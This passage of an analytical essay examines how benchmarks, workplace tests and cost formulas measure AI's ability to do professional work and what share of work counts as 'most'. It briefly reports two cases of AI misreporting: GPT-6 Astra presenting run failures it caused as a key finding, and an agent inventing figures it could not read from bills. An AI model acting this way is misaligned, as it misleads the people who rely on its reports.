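| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 4% | 30% |

Agents scored far lower on the Remote Labor Index, which has tidy inputs, than on APEX-Agents, which has the most clutter. This suggests that clutter was not the main obstacle, but the three tests differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of context.

APEX-Agents scores then rose quickly. In February the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 30%. By autumn 2026, *APEX Benchmarks*, the results page of Mercor, which built the test, listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5%, Opus 5.5 at 73.5% and Fable 5.1 at 68.6%, each with a margin of error of about five points.

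These figures may not be comparable, because the autumn leaderboard links to version 1.1 of the task set. It also links to agent software with "truncated tools" in its name, so Mercor may have cut down the tools that agents use. Brand and Burnham had criticised the earlier set of 79 tools, many of which only repackaged Python libraries, and suspected that the tools were holding models back. Better tools could raise scores without any improvement in the models. Some of the rise probably does reflect better models, since scores on the Remote Labor Index also rose a lot during 2026. Only a run of Opus 4.6 on version 1.1 would show how much.

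Mercor's leaderboards give a rough check on the effect of clutter. APEX-1, an older Mercor benchmark, has text tasks from similar professions that a model answers in a single turn, without searching a folder. Fable 5.1 scored 73.8% on it, about five points more than on APEX-Agents, a gap that chance could explain. This is weak evidence because the tasks differ, but it suggests that strong models now cope fairly well with a cluttered folder as long as the request is clear.

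Artificial Analysis' AA-Briefcase simulates projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of documents, so deciding what to read becomes a substantial part of the work. But the agent still starts from a project that somebody else has set up.

### Projects that took weeks

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) collected longer projects for a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. More than 250 professionals contributed projects they had already completed, which had taken them days or weeks. The benchmark has about 1,500 tasks in 55 fields of digital work. The agent works on a virtual computer with the relevant professional software, and a program scores the files it produces, mostly without a human or AI judge.

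The researchers divided about 150 public tasks into three tiers:

| Tier | Tasks | Full passes, Codex with GPT-5.5 | Full passes, Claude Code with Fable 5 | Average score, Codex with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term: work that agents can partly complete | 67 | 38.1% | 34.3% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum: at least one task from every field | 55 | 22.7% | 20.9% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam: the hardest work | 38 | 0% | 0% | 11.2% |

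On the hardest tier, the average full-pass rate across the main set-ups was below 1%, and the best set-ups each fully passed one of the 38 tasks (2.6%). Sun and colleagues put the hardest tasks in this tier to leave room for future progress, so these results don't mean that AI can do less than 1% of professional work. The Full-Spectrum tier is a better guide to breadth, and there the best set-up fully passed 23.6% of tasks. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, so the systems of late 2026 may do considerably better.

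In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) also criticize Agents' Last Exam for sampling tasks by occupation. They add that many tasks don't justify paying for the strongest models. An estimate of AI's share of all work still has to include those tasks.

Sun and colleagues also sorted the failures of Claude Code with Opus 4.7 by cause, and found that in about three-quarters the agent had misunderstood the task or chosen a bad approach. The researchers blame a lack of specialist knowledge, because agents often wrote improvised scripts when a professional would have used the software made for the job. This supports the view that working out what to do is much of the difficulty, even when the request is complete.

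The need for automatic scoring also excludes some of the most open-ended work. Sun and colleagues say they would reject, for example, a request to design a role-playing game with monsters, because a program has nothing definite to check. They would accept a request to reproduce a particular existing game, because a program can compare the maps, characters and events with the original. A game designer would recognise both as real work, but the second does not require deciding what would make a good game.

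### Tasks from one real workplace

Employers can avoid some of these problems by testing AI on their own work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposed testing AI on tasks that people do regularly and repeating the test as models improve. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, tried this on his own job in February 2026, and AI failed every task. He expected that to change by the end of the decade.

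*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the organisation expanded Ho's test into the Epoch Automation Reports. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), each model received its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and received no help.

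The testers scored the results by the standards they would apply to staff. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch was content to automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting an average of 65% of the rubric items.

Hong and colleagues nevertheless count every task as a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised each piece of work if an employee had submitted it. They also warn that 65% does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, since they may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments.

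A partly correct result can mislead, as one of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes shows. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who saw only the write-up might have believed this, so somebody would have had to check the experiment itself to catch the mistake.

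The models also struggled with judgement in design. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but produced a chart with too much information. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one. The leading models did better on coding and data analysis, where the goal was clearer. The open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

Newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, still fell short in Hong's November test, which included the top two models on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

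The average rubric score is a poor guide to how many tasks an AI system has finished. On the easiest tier of Agents' Last Exam, Codex averaged about 65% and fully passed 38% of the tasks. In Epoch's test, the leading models also averaged about 65% but passed none. An employer could hand over the tasks that Codex passed, if there were a reliable way to identify them, but someone would have to fix every piece of work from Epoch's test.

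The zero pass rate also partly reflects how Epoch chose the tasks. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If they had kept the task with the other 11 and Fable 5.1 had passed it, the pass rate would have been one in 12, or 8%. A test that drops each task once AI can do it will always make automation look as if it has hardly started. To estimate the share of work that AI can do, Epoch would have to keep the old tasks in the total and weight them by the staff time they used to take.

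### How far these results generalise

With only 11 tasks, even if they were a random sample of Epoch's work, a model that failed them all could have a true pass rate as high as about 24%. Epoch is also an unusual employer. Its staff publish AI research, and its standards for charts and experiments may be higher than those of many offices. A company that mostly processes invoices might find that AI meets its standards on far more tasks.

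The conditions may also have been harder than an ordinary first week at work. New employees ask questions, show people early versions and learn from the comments. Managers often revise good employees' first drafts, so many people would also fail if any work that needs revision counted as a failure. Testers could make the comparison fairer by giving several new employees the same files and one attempt, with nobody to ask. Or they could give the models the usual feedback and measure how much staff time it took.

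More employers could run the same kind of test to broaden the sample. Each would set its own standards, so the results would be hard to average. But if hundreds of workplaces found that AI handled clear requests and failed at open-ended ones, Epoch's result would look typical.

Freelance work is the strongest case for self-contained tasks. Brand and Burnham criticise GDPval for being much tidier than office work, but think the Remote Labor Index's tidy files are more realistic because freelance projects come with less context. A client who wants an animation doesn't usually expect the freelancer to know the company's strategy. A high score on the index would be good evidence about freelance projects of that kind. It would be weaker evidence about permanent jobs, where a company may value an employee partly for knowing what it tried last year and whom to ask.

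### What high scores would imply for jobs

Brand and Burnham concluded that even a saturated score on GDPval wouldn't mean AI could take over whole professions, and their conclusion applies to all three benchmarks. They expected AI to change people's jobs much as coding agents had already changed programming. To learn whether AI could replace a worker, they wanted tests of more complete projects in messy, real workplaces.

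Epoch's experience so far fits that forecast. Fable 5.1 scored 69% on APEX-Agents, yet Epoch would not have accepted any of its work on the 11 tasks without changes. Staff handed over part of the chart-making and kept doing the rest themselves. This is only modest support for the forecast, because Burnham worked on both the forecast and the later test, and Epoch is a single workplace.

AI could still remove many jobs without being able to do any one of them from start to finish. Suppose five people in a team each spend two days a week finding out what clients need and three days producing it. If AI took over all the production, which is 60% of the team's hours, two people could do the remaining ten days of work. Checking the AI's work would take some of the time saved, but employers could also reorganise projects so that more of the work came with a clear brief.

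Whether an AI system qualifies as AGI can depend on whether the definition is based on tasks or jobs. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. He judges that Fable 5.2 "almost" meets this definition, but notes that it excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

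## Cost and time compared with a human worker

An AI system can do a task as well as a professional and still be too expensive or too slow to replace one. If an analyst's report costs $50 and the AI's costs $500, the company will keep the analyst. A call centre couldn't use a system that took a week to answer each complaint, however good the answers were. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index would count both systems as successful, because neither headline score includes a limit on cost or time.

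A definition can exclude AI systems that cost more than a human worker by requiring cost parity, meaning that AI work of acceptable quality, including checking and rework, costs no more than the human's. Few definitions do this. Grace and colleagues asked survey respondents about machines that work "better and more cheaply" than people, and Hendrycks and colleagues attach a similar condition to "Replacement AI". OpenAI's Charter mentions neither cost nor speed, although "outperform" could include both. Morris and colleagues' levels rate only performance and generality.

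There is a case for leaving cost out because prices change quickly. A system that costs twice as much as a worker this year might cost half as much next year without getting any better at the job. A level meant to warn governments about what AI can do should probably leave out price, but one meant to show when employers could replace workers has to include it.

### From 90 times faster to 1.12 times faster

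OpenAI's researchers found that leading models could complete GDPval tasks roughly a hundred times faster and more cheaply than experts. As Axios noted, those figures count only the model's running time and API fees. They leave out the human oversight that real use would need.

Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated what happens when an expert checks the model's work. For the average task, in either minutes or dollars, let

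- *H* be what the professional's work takes;
- *M* be what the model's run takes;
- *R* be what an expert's review of the model's work takes.

The naive comparison divides the human's time or cost by the model's and leaves out the model's win rate. The human takes 404 minutes and GPT-5 about 4.5, so the model is 90 times faster. The human's work costs $361 and GPT-5's about 76 cents, so the human costs 474 times as much.

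The more realistic calculation is called "try once, then fix it". An expert runs the model once and reviews the deliverable. If it is good enough, the expert uses it, and if not, the expert does the whole task by hand. Every task therefore takes *M* + *R*, and a share 1 − *w* of tasks takes *H* as well:

expected time or cost = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) · *H*

An expert working without AI takes 404 minutes and costs $361 per task. GPT-5 takes 4.5 minutes and costs $0.76, and reviewing its output takes the expert 109 minutes and costs $86 on average. GPT-5's win rate is 0.39, so the expert is assumed to redo the other 61% of tasks. The expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is 44 minutes less than without AI (1.12 times faster). The expected cost is 0.76 + 86 + 0.61 × 361, or about $307, which is 1.18 times cheaper.

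| Model | Win rate | Naive speed-up | Speed-up with review | Naive cost saving | Cost saving with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 5,172× | 0.90× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1,265× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 480× | 1.13× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 474× | 1.18× |

Each stronger model had worse naive ratios but better ratios when review was included. GPT-4o was the fastest and cheapest of the four models, but its work was so rarely good enough that an expert who used it and reviewed its output would have lost time and money.

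In December 2025 OpenAI said GPT-5.2 worked more than 11 times as fast as professionals, at less than 1% of their cost. That speed-up was much smaller than GPT-5's, which was 90-fold, but GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of its comparisons. If people's working and review times stayed the same, using GPT-5.2 would have made the expert at least 1.5 times as fast and cut costs by a factor of at least 1.8.

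### Ties and usable work

Patwardhan and colleagues define *w* as how often graders rate the model's deliverable better than the human's, but the 39.0% they use for GPT-5 almost certainly includes ties. OpenAI later put GPT-5's clear wins alone at 35.5%, which would give a 1.08-fold speed-up and a 1.13-fold cost saving.

Including ties makes sense, since an expert who thinks the model's draft is as good as her own would use it. She might also use a slightly worse one. Counting GPT-5's deliverables that lost the comparison but were still usable raised its share of acceptable work to about 82%. That estimate is probably somewhat high, but with *w* = 0.82 the speed-up would be 2.2-fold and the cost saving 2.4-fold. Lowering the standard from "as good as a professional's" to "usable" therefore affects these estimates far more than including or excluding ties.

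### The break-even win rate

Using the model saves something when

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) · *H* < *H*

Subtracting *H* from both sides and rearranging gives

*w* > (*M* + *R*) / *H*

GPT-5 breaks even on time at a win rate of 28% (113.5/404) and on cost at 24% (86.76/361). A model could therefore reach cost parity while losing three-quarters of its comparisons with professionals. A model whose work professionals can't tell from a colleague's might still miss cost parity if that work took too long to check.

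If the model never fails (*w* = 1), the speed-up is *H*/(*M* + *R*), or about 3.6-fold, and the cost saving is about 4.2-fold. Better output cannot raise these limits while an expert still spends 109 minutes on every review. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) compares this ceiling with Amdahl's law in computing, which says that the part of a program that cannot be sped up limits the speed-up of the whole. If a level required AI to make experts ten times faster on these tasks, the model's run and the review together could take no more than 40 minutes.

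The 3.6-fold ceiling depends on how GDPval measured *R*. Patwardhan and colleagues used the time graders spent on a task when they first saw it, which includes reading the request and the reference files. Graders also had to read at least two deliverables. An expert who had set the task would already know the background and might need much less than 109 minutes.

The Remote Labor Index's evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average to check the work, less than 1% of the freelancers' working time. If a client could check it that fast, and only review time counted, the work could be done about 150 times faster. But the evaluators had a finished version to compare it with and could stop at the first disqualifying flaw, whereas a client who intends to publish an animation has to find every flaw.

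### Averages hide the tasks worth delegating

An employer can save more time by using AI only on the kinds of task it does well. Suppose a model succeeds on 60% of one kind of task and 10% of another, the two kinds are equally common, and GPT-5's times apply to both. Its average success rate is 35%, and using it on every task saves an average of 28 minutes per task. Using it only on the first kind saves an average of 129 minutes on each of those tasks and loses no time on the second kind, so the average saving across all tasks is 64 minutes.

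A task-share test with a cost condition should therefore check cost parity for each kind of task, as the general formula does, instead of for the average. In this example, the system passes on half the tasks, but a check of the average would pass it on all of them, including the half where it wastes 73 minutes per task.

Patwardhan and colleagues also consider an expert who keeps asking the model until it succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *w*, the expert needs 1/*w* attempts on average, which take an expected (*M* + *R*)/*w* in total. For GPT-5 this is 291 minutes, a 1.39-fold speed-up, with a 1.63-fold cost saving.

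These figures assume that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If GPT-5 always succeeded on 39% of tasks and never on the rest, every retry would fail and take the expert another two hours, so the figures would underestimate the time needed. Patwardhan and colleagues expect the figures to overestimate it, because an expert would improve the prompt after a failure and review the next version faster, but they didn't measure either effect.

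### What the formulas leave out

The calculation excludes the time spent writing the request. Lijo's model of AI-assisted work includes the time spent specifying the task, which could be substantial for a seven-hour job. If the expert took more than 44 minutes to write the request and collect the files, GPT-5's whole saving would disappear.

Other omissions make AI look worse than it is. The formula leaves out the time spent checking people's work, which often needs review too. If a supervisor spent the same 109 minutes reviewing each professional's deliverable, the task would take 513 minutes without AI and 426 with it, a 1.20-fold speed-up for GPT-5. The formula also doesn't account for the chance that the professional's version is unusable.

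An expert would also usually fix a failed draft rather than start over, for example by replacing one bad chart in a good report. If fixing the draft took half as long as doing the task by hand, GPT-5's speed-up would be 1.7-fold, so whether experts start over matters more than whether anyone reviews the human's work.

The savings also exclude the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Lijo offers a way to include errors that get past the reviewer without having to agree on how long each one takes to fix. Dividing the time saved per task by the number of extra errors per task gives the break-even time for fixing an error. In Lijo's example, a tool that saves 18 minutes a task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks is worth using if an error takes less than 18/0.03, or 600 minutes, to fix.

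GPT-5 saves 44 minutes a task. If it caused one extra severe error in every hundred tasks, it would save 4,400 minutes, or about 73 hours of work, for each of those errors. A wrong total in an internal spreadsheet would probably do less harm than those hours are worth, but a wrong diagnosis could easily do more.

### When nobody needs to check

The 90-fold figure would apply to real work if the expert could use GPT-5's output without reading it. Lijo imagines two analysts who each ask a model for a brief that takes 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and sends it after six minutes. Measured by time alone, the second analyst is more productive, but someone else has to deal with the errors.

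Lijo estimates when skipping the check makes sense. Let κ be the average time it takes to find an error if there is one, *r* the time to repair it, and *c* the cost in minutes if it gets through. Checking pays only if the model's error rate is above

κ / (*c* − *r*)

If checking a draft takes five minutes on average, repairing an error takes ten, and missing one loses ten hours, checking saves time only when more than 5/590 of drafts, or about 0.85%, contain an error. An employer would need to check 352 drafts without finding an error to be 95% confident that a model's error rate was below that threshold. This would be a practical test of "highly autonomous", and far stricter than winning half of GDPval's comparisons.

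The result depends on a simple model in which a person's chance of finding a remaining error stays the same from minute to minute. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) allows the cost of checking to rise with its depth, because obvious mistakes come first and later ones may require redoing the calculation or asking another expert. A reviewer would then find more errors in the first half-hour than in the last.

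Telling reviewers that a model is reliable can also make them careless. Lijo had an AI reviewer check AI-written briefs that each contained nine figures. When the reviewer was told that the drafting model's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer figures, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When it was told the true rate, none did. An AI reviewer isn't good evidence about how people behave, though people make this mistake too.

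Some work is also cheap to produce but slow to verify. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) separates the cost of automating a task from the cost of verifying it, which rises when feedback is slow. A model could draft a five-year business plan in minutes, but nobody could fully check it for years. Such tasks might not reach cost parity however cheap the model became.

### Whose hours and whose wage

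The value of *H* is uncertain. Patwardhan and colleagues use 404 minutes (about 6.7 hours) in the formulas but report a mean of 9.5 hours elsewhere for the same 220 tasks, and they don't explain the difference. Using 9.5 hours raises GPT-5's speed-up from 1.12-fold to 1.24-fold and the ceiling from 3.6-fold to 5-fold. Both times are based on the experts' own estimates, which other professionals reviewed.

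The result also depends on which human does the work. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task is one that takes two hours for someone with little context, such as a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who knows the project would be faster. If a professional could do GDPval's tasks in half the time but still needed the same amount of time to review the AI's output, the break-even win rate would be 56%, and using GPT-5 would slow her down.

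Patwardhan and colleagues think pricing their experts' hours at median wages understates the cost, because the experts were highly experienced. Median wages also leave out employers' other costs, such as insurance and office space.

On GDPval, the wage level barely affects the break-even win rate, because higher pay raises the cost of reviewing the work as much as the cost of doing it. The rate stays at 24% if everyone's pay doubles and would be only 26% if pay fell by 90%. The gap between the worker's wage and the reviewer's matters much more. If AI does a junior lawyer's work and a senior lawyer on twice the pay has to check it, the break-even rate rises to 48%, above GPT-5's win rate.

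### Autoflation

Mazeika and colleagues included a cost measure in the Remote Labor Index, which they call autoflation. It works like a price index for a fixed basket of goods, and measures how much AI could lower the price of the index's projects. For each project, take whichever is cheaper, the freelancer's price or the cheapest successful AI attempt:

autoflation = 1 − Σ min( cost(*H*), minⱼ cost(AIⱼ) ) / Σ cost(*H*)

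Here cost(*H*) is the freelancer's price and cost(AIⱼ) is what system *j* costs to run. If a system fails a project, its cost counts as infinite, so the formula uses the freelancer's price.

Assigning an infinite cost to bad work conveniently excludes it, but also leaves out the money spent on failed attempts. Suppose a client has four projects, priced at $100, $200, $300 and $400, and tries AI on each for $20. If only the $200 project succeeds, the $60 spent on the other three isn't counted.

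| What the client counts | Total cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancers only | $1,000 | – |
| Autoflation: the successful AI run and three freelancers | $820 | 18% |
| The same, plus three failed AI runs at $20 | $880 | 12% |
| The same, plus four reviews at $30 | $1,000 | 0% |

Autoflation is 18%, but a client who had to pay for the failures and the reviews would save nothing. The gap between autoflation and a client's actual savings can widen as researchers test more systems, because the formula uses the cheapest success for each project. A real client wouldn't know in advance which system would succeed, and might have to pay for several attempts and check them all.

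Autoflation is therefore best read as an upper limit on what a client could save by always picking the right system and never needing to check its work. That limit was very low in October 2025. The projects that Manus completed made up 1.2% of the total price, so Manus could have lowered that price by at most 1.2%, even if it had been free. Autoflation is still useful for tracking change over time, as long as it isn't treated as money saved.

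Most of the freelancers' prices are for projects from the past five years. Mazeika and colleagues didn't adjust them for inflation and think the work would probably cost more now.

### What one accepted project could cost

By summer 2026, running the models had become a substantial expense. The Center for AI Safety allowed Claude Fable 5 up to $150 per project, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 up to $50 each. If Fable 5 had used its full budget on all 240 projects, the total would have been $36,000, or about $950 for each of the 38 projects it completed acceptably. The average freelance price was $633.

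| Model | Budget limit per project | Projects accepted | Highest possible cost per accepted project |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $50 | 15 | $800 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $50 | 20 | $600 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $150 | 38 | $947 |

The Center set the limits high enough that most projects would finish before reaching them, so the true costs were lower, but it didn't publish the average cost. If the accepted projects were worth $633 each, Fable 5 would have broken even at an average of $100 per attempt, not counting the cost of review. If they were worth $200, the median price, the break-even average would have been $32. The second case is plausible because the few successes in 2025 were mostly on cheap projects.

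Dividing the cost per attempt by the pass rate gives the average cost of an accepted project across the whole set, not the cost of retrying one particular project until it succeeds. Fable 5's 15.8% is the share of projects it completed, and nobody knows how often a second attempt would succeed after a first one failed.

A higher pass rate greatly lowers the cost per accepted project. Fable 5.2 completed 99 of the 240 projects in November. If the $150 limit still applied, it would cost at most $364 per accepted project, well below the average price. The client could then hire freelancers for the other 141 projects and still save money if reviews cost less than about $110 for each of the 240 projects.

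### Long office tasks

GPT-5's run on an average GDPval task cost less than a dollar. Costs can be much higher on AA-Briefcase, where a task can involve hundreds of files. *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that at launch in June 2026, Fable 5 had the highest score and cost more than $31 a task, while DeepSeek V4 Flash cost about four cents. GLM-5.2, the best open-weights model, cost less than a quarter as much as Claude Opus 4.8 and scored about 90 Elo points lower.

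A professional on $60 an hour earns $31 in about half an hour, so $31 per task is cheap if the task would otherwise take a person a day. But Fable 5 met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks, which works out to about $1,000 for each task that needed no correction. The other 97% still had some value, and many might have needed only small repairs. Artificial Analysis didn't publish how long people would take, so we can't tell from either figure whether Fable 5 reached cost parity.

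The models were fast. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the average time per task at about 23 minutes for Opus 4.8, 16 for GLM-5.2 and 11 for GPT-5.5, and estimated 28.5 for Fable 5. These figures are now several months old, and the top 15 entries on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* leaderboard in December 2026 were all models released since July.

### Agents and people on the same tasks

Few researchers have timed agents and workers doing identical work. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared them on tasks such as data analysis, writing and design. On the tasks both completed successfully, agents took 88.3% less time. Workers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while an agent running on GPT-4o cost $0.94 and one running on Claude Sonnet 4 cost $2.39.

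The agents succeeded much less often than the people, and their failures weren't always easy to spot. One agent couldn't read figures from images of bills, so it invented plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet. A reviewer could catch this only by going back to the bills, which would mean redoing most of the original job.

By the earlier formula, if the Claude agent succeeded half the time and a person redid the failures, the employer would save money as long as review cost less than 0.5 × $24.79 − $2.39, or about $10 per task. At the same hourly rate, $10 would pay for about 40% of the time a person needs to do the task.

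The same researchers found that AI sped up people's work by 24.3% when they used it for particular steps, and slowed it by 17.7% when they handed over the whole task. People who delegated whole tasks spent extra time reviewing and debugging. They may also have been less skilled, so delegation may not have caused the whole slowdown. The models date from 2025, and better ones would leave less to debug.

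Even a randomised experiment can leave it unclear how AI affects working time. METR's 2025 study of experienced software developers found that AI tools made them 19% slower. Lijo reanalysed the study's 246 tasks and found a slowdown of either 19% or 24%, depending on how the average was defined. Because developers did each task only once, either with or without AI, the share of tasks on which AI helped could be anywhere from 3% to 82%.

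The choice of average can even reverse a result. Suppose AI adds six minutes to each of nine one-hour tasks and takes three hours off a ten-hour one. It slows the worker down on 90% of her tasks but saves her 11% of her total hours. AI would therefore fail a test of whether it is faster at "most tasks", even though it saves time overall. Lijo recommends comparing total hours, which is what a manager would want to know.

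### Token prices and the cost of an hour's work

Developers charge for models by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. A model with a higher price per token can still be cheaper per task. OpenAI charged 40% more per token for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-5.1, but found that GPT-5.2 cost less to reach a given quality on several tests because it used fewer tokens. A model has to use about 29% fewer tokens to cancel out a 40% price rise. For this reason, SemiAnalysis argues that buyers should compare cost per task.

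The cost of reaching a given level of performance can fall very fast. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Pro beat a score from the previous year on ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract puzzles, at about 1/390 of the cost. Costs for office work may not fall as fast, but even a 39-fold fall would reduce the cost of work that now reaches Fable 5's $150 limit to about $4.

Cheaper tokens would hardly change how much GPT-5 saves on GDPval. Running the model accounts for 76 cents of the $307 expected cost, so even a free model would save only about 0.2% more. When review and rework make up nearly all of the cost, AI gets cheaper mainly when its work is right more often or easier to check. Token prices matter more on the long projects, where a run can cost more than a small commission is worth.

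The best models also do longer tasks by using more tokens, which could cancel out falling prices. The philosopher Toby Ord examined this in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* in December 2025, using a METR chart that plots performance against spending. He divided the cost of the longest task a model can complete half the time by the hours a person would need for it. A human software engineer cost $120 an hour. At their most economical, Grok 4 cost $0.40 and OpenAI's o3 cost $40 per hour of human work. But o3 cost about $350 an hour on the longest tasks it could manage, almost three times the engineer's rate. GPT-5's cost rose from about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 an hour on two-hour tasks.

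Ord calls this moderate evidence that the hourly cost of agents is rising exponentially and that some models already cost nearly as much as people. If so, AI would first become able to do long tasks at a price few employers would pay, and would match human costs only later. AI would then reach a level defined without a cost condition earlier than the same level with one, possibly by a growing margin.

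The dollar figures are less reliable than they look. Ord had only a few models to compare, and METR had estimated the prices of some OpenAI models from those of an older one, so those prices may be several times too high. Dividing a spending limit by a typical task length can also overstate the hourly cost. Suppose a model needs a $40 limit to complete some eight-hour tasks, and those successes raise its measured range to two hours. Dividing $40 by two gives $20 an hour, but the eight-hour tasks cost at most $5 an hour, and the two-hour tasks may have cost much less than $20 an hour. Recording spending and success for each task would avoid this problem.

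### Waiting time and working time

GDPval's formula adds the model's running time to the expert's time, as if the expert did no other work while waiting. This makes little difference for GPT-5, which takes 4.5 minutes. But GPT-5.2 might take up to 37 minutes, and if the expert does other work during that time, the speed-up rises from about 1.5-fold to about 1.8-fold. Lijo's model separates waiting time from checking time, so either can be counted without the other.

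Whether working time or delivery time matters more depends on the job. An employer who pays by the hour cares mostly about working time, but someone with a five o'clock filing deadline cares about when the document is ready and might pay for an hour of review to get it that afternoon.

The Center for AI Safety limits agents to 24 hours per project, which is longer than the 11.5 working hours the median project took a freelancer. But an agent can work through the night, while a freelancer who spends six hours a day on a project would need two days for the median project and nearly five for one of average length.

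Agents can also work in parallel, but an expert has to review their work one deliverable at a time. If she started ten GDPval tasks at once, GPT-5 would finish all ten in about five minutes, and she would then need 18 hours to review them. In a 40-hour week she could review 22 deliverables, however many agents she ran, compared with the six she could produce herself.

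## How large a share counts as most work

OpenAI's phrase "most economically valuable work" leaves open whether the share is of tasks, hours, wages or occupations. Suppose an economy has 100 workers in three occupations, each made up of ten tasks:

| Occupation | Workers | Hourly pay | Tasks AI can do | Share of hours those tasks take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data clerk | 20 | $20 | 10 of 10 | 100% |
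| Care worker | 60 | $20 | 4 of 10 | 20% |
| Lawyer | 20 | $100 | 8 of 10 | 70% |

If everyone works the same hours, and each occupation's pay is the same whatever the task, the AI system's share of the work comes out as:

| Unit | Share |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 73% |
| Wages paid for the tasks it can do | 57% |
| Hours | 46% |
| Occupations it can do completely | 33% |
| Workers in those occupations | 20% |
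| Wages of those workers | 11% |

If "most" means more than half, the system passes when measured by tasks or by wages paid for tasks, and fails on the other four measures. Wages can be measured in two ways, which give 57% and 11%, so a tester who decides to use wages still has to choose between them.

A threshold for occupations also needs two numbers: how many occupations, and how much of each. *ETAI White Paper* (2024) cites an estimate from the time of GPT-4 that AI would significantly affect at least half the tasks in 19% of US jobs, and at least a tenth of the tasks in 80% of them. On those figures AI affects most jobs if a tenth of the tasks is enough, and a minority if it has to be half. (Affecting a task is also much easier than doing it.)

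At 100%, the choice of unit makes no difference, because a system that can do every task can do every job. This makes it even odder that the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave forecasts for "all tasks" and "all occupations" that were 69 years apart.

### Half of all jobs, weighted by pay

Few people have named a number, but Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested about 50% of jobs, weighted by money, in a podcast interview transcribed in *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025). The threshold applies to jobs in which a machine passes what he called the economic Turing test. An employer tries out an agent in a particular job for one to three months, and if the employer decides to hire it and it turns out to be a machine, the machine has passed for that job. Testers would repeat this for a basket of jobs, much as statisticians price a basket of goods to measure inflation.

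Mann said that he hadn't invented the test and that the exact threshold didn't matter much. He offered it as a test for "transformative AI", a term he preferred to AGI because it is about AI's effects on society and the economy rather than whether AI can do everything people can.

He counts whole jobs, weighted by pay, which gives 11% in the example economy if a hire has to be able to do every task. But employers don't usually insist on that. If law firms were willing to hire a lawyer who needed help with two tasks out of ten, the lawyers' jobs would count too, and the share would rise to 67%. The result therefore depends heavily on how much help employers will accept. A trial of several months has a big advantage over the benchmarks because it gives the agent time to learn how the company works. But it would also be slow and expensive, and employers would always know whether a person or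 an AI was doing the care work.

A much stricter rule could require AI to be capable of filling, for example, more than 90% of the roles that existed in 2025, even if employers hadn't handed them over. Counting roles before they are handed over would bring forward the date when AI meets the threshold. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) found that, in every major group of occupations, AI is predicted to speed up more tasks than people noticeably use Claude for. Saving someone time still falls far short of filling their role, so these predictions can't show how near AI is to such a threshold.

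Mann's claim that the exact number hardly matters depends on how fast the share is rising. On the Remote Labor Index, the best system in July 2026 had 38 successes and 202 failures, and the best in November had 99 and 141. The odds of success nearly quadrupled in about four months. Going from 50% to 90% raises the odds from 1 to 9, which would take about seven months at the same pace. A seven-month difference wouldn't matter to a historian, but it might matter to the parties to a contract. The pace may well not hold, since a better set-up may explain part of the rise and the last projects that AI learns to complete could be much harder than the rest.

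### From tasks to whole jobs

An AI must be able to do a high share of tasks before it can do most jobs completely. Suppose every job consists of *n* tasks, and the AI has the same chance *p* of being able to do each one, regardless of the others. The share of jobs it can do completely is then *pⁿ*.

| Tasks within reach | Jobs of 10 tasks fully covered | Jobs of 20 tasks fully covered |
|---|---|---|
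| 50% | 0.1% | about 0% |
| 80% | 11% | 1% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |

To do half of the ten-task jobs, the system must be able to do about 93% of all tasks. With 20 tasks per job, which is roughly what O\*NET lists, the figure is 97%. A system could therefore become able to do most tasks years before it could do most jobs.

But hard tasks probably aren't scattered at random. A system that can't handle physical objects will fail at much of a roofer's job and very little of an accountant's. Keep the share of tasks at 80% and the jobs at ten tasks each, and change only where the hard tasks are:

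- If every job has exactly two hard tasks, the system can do no job completely.
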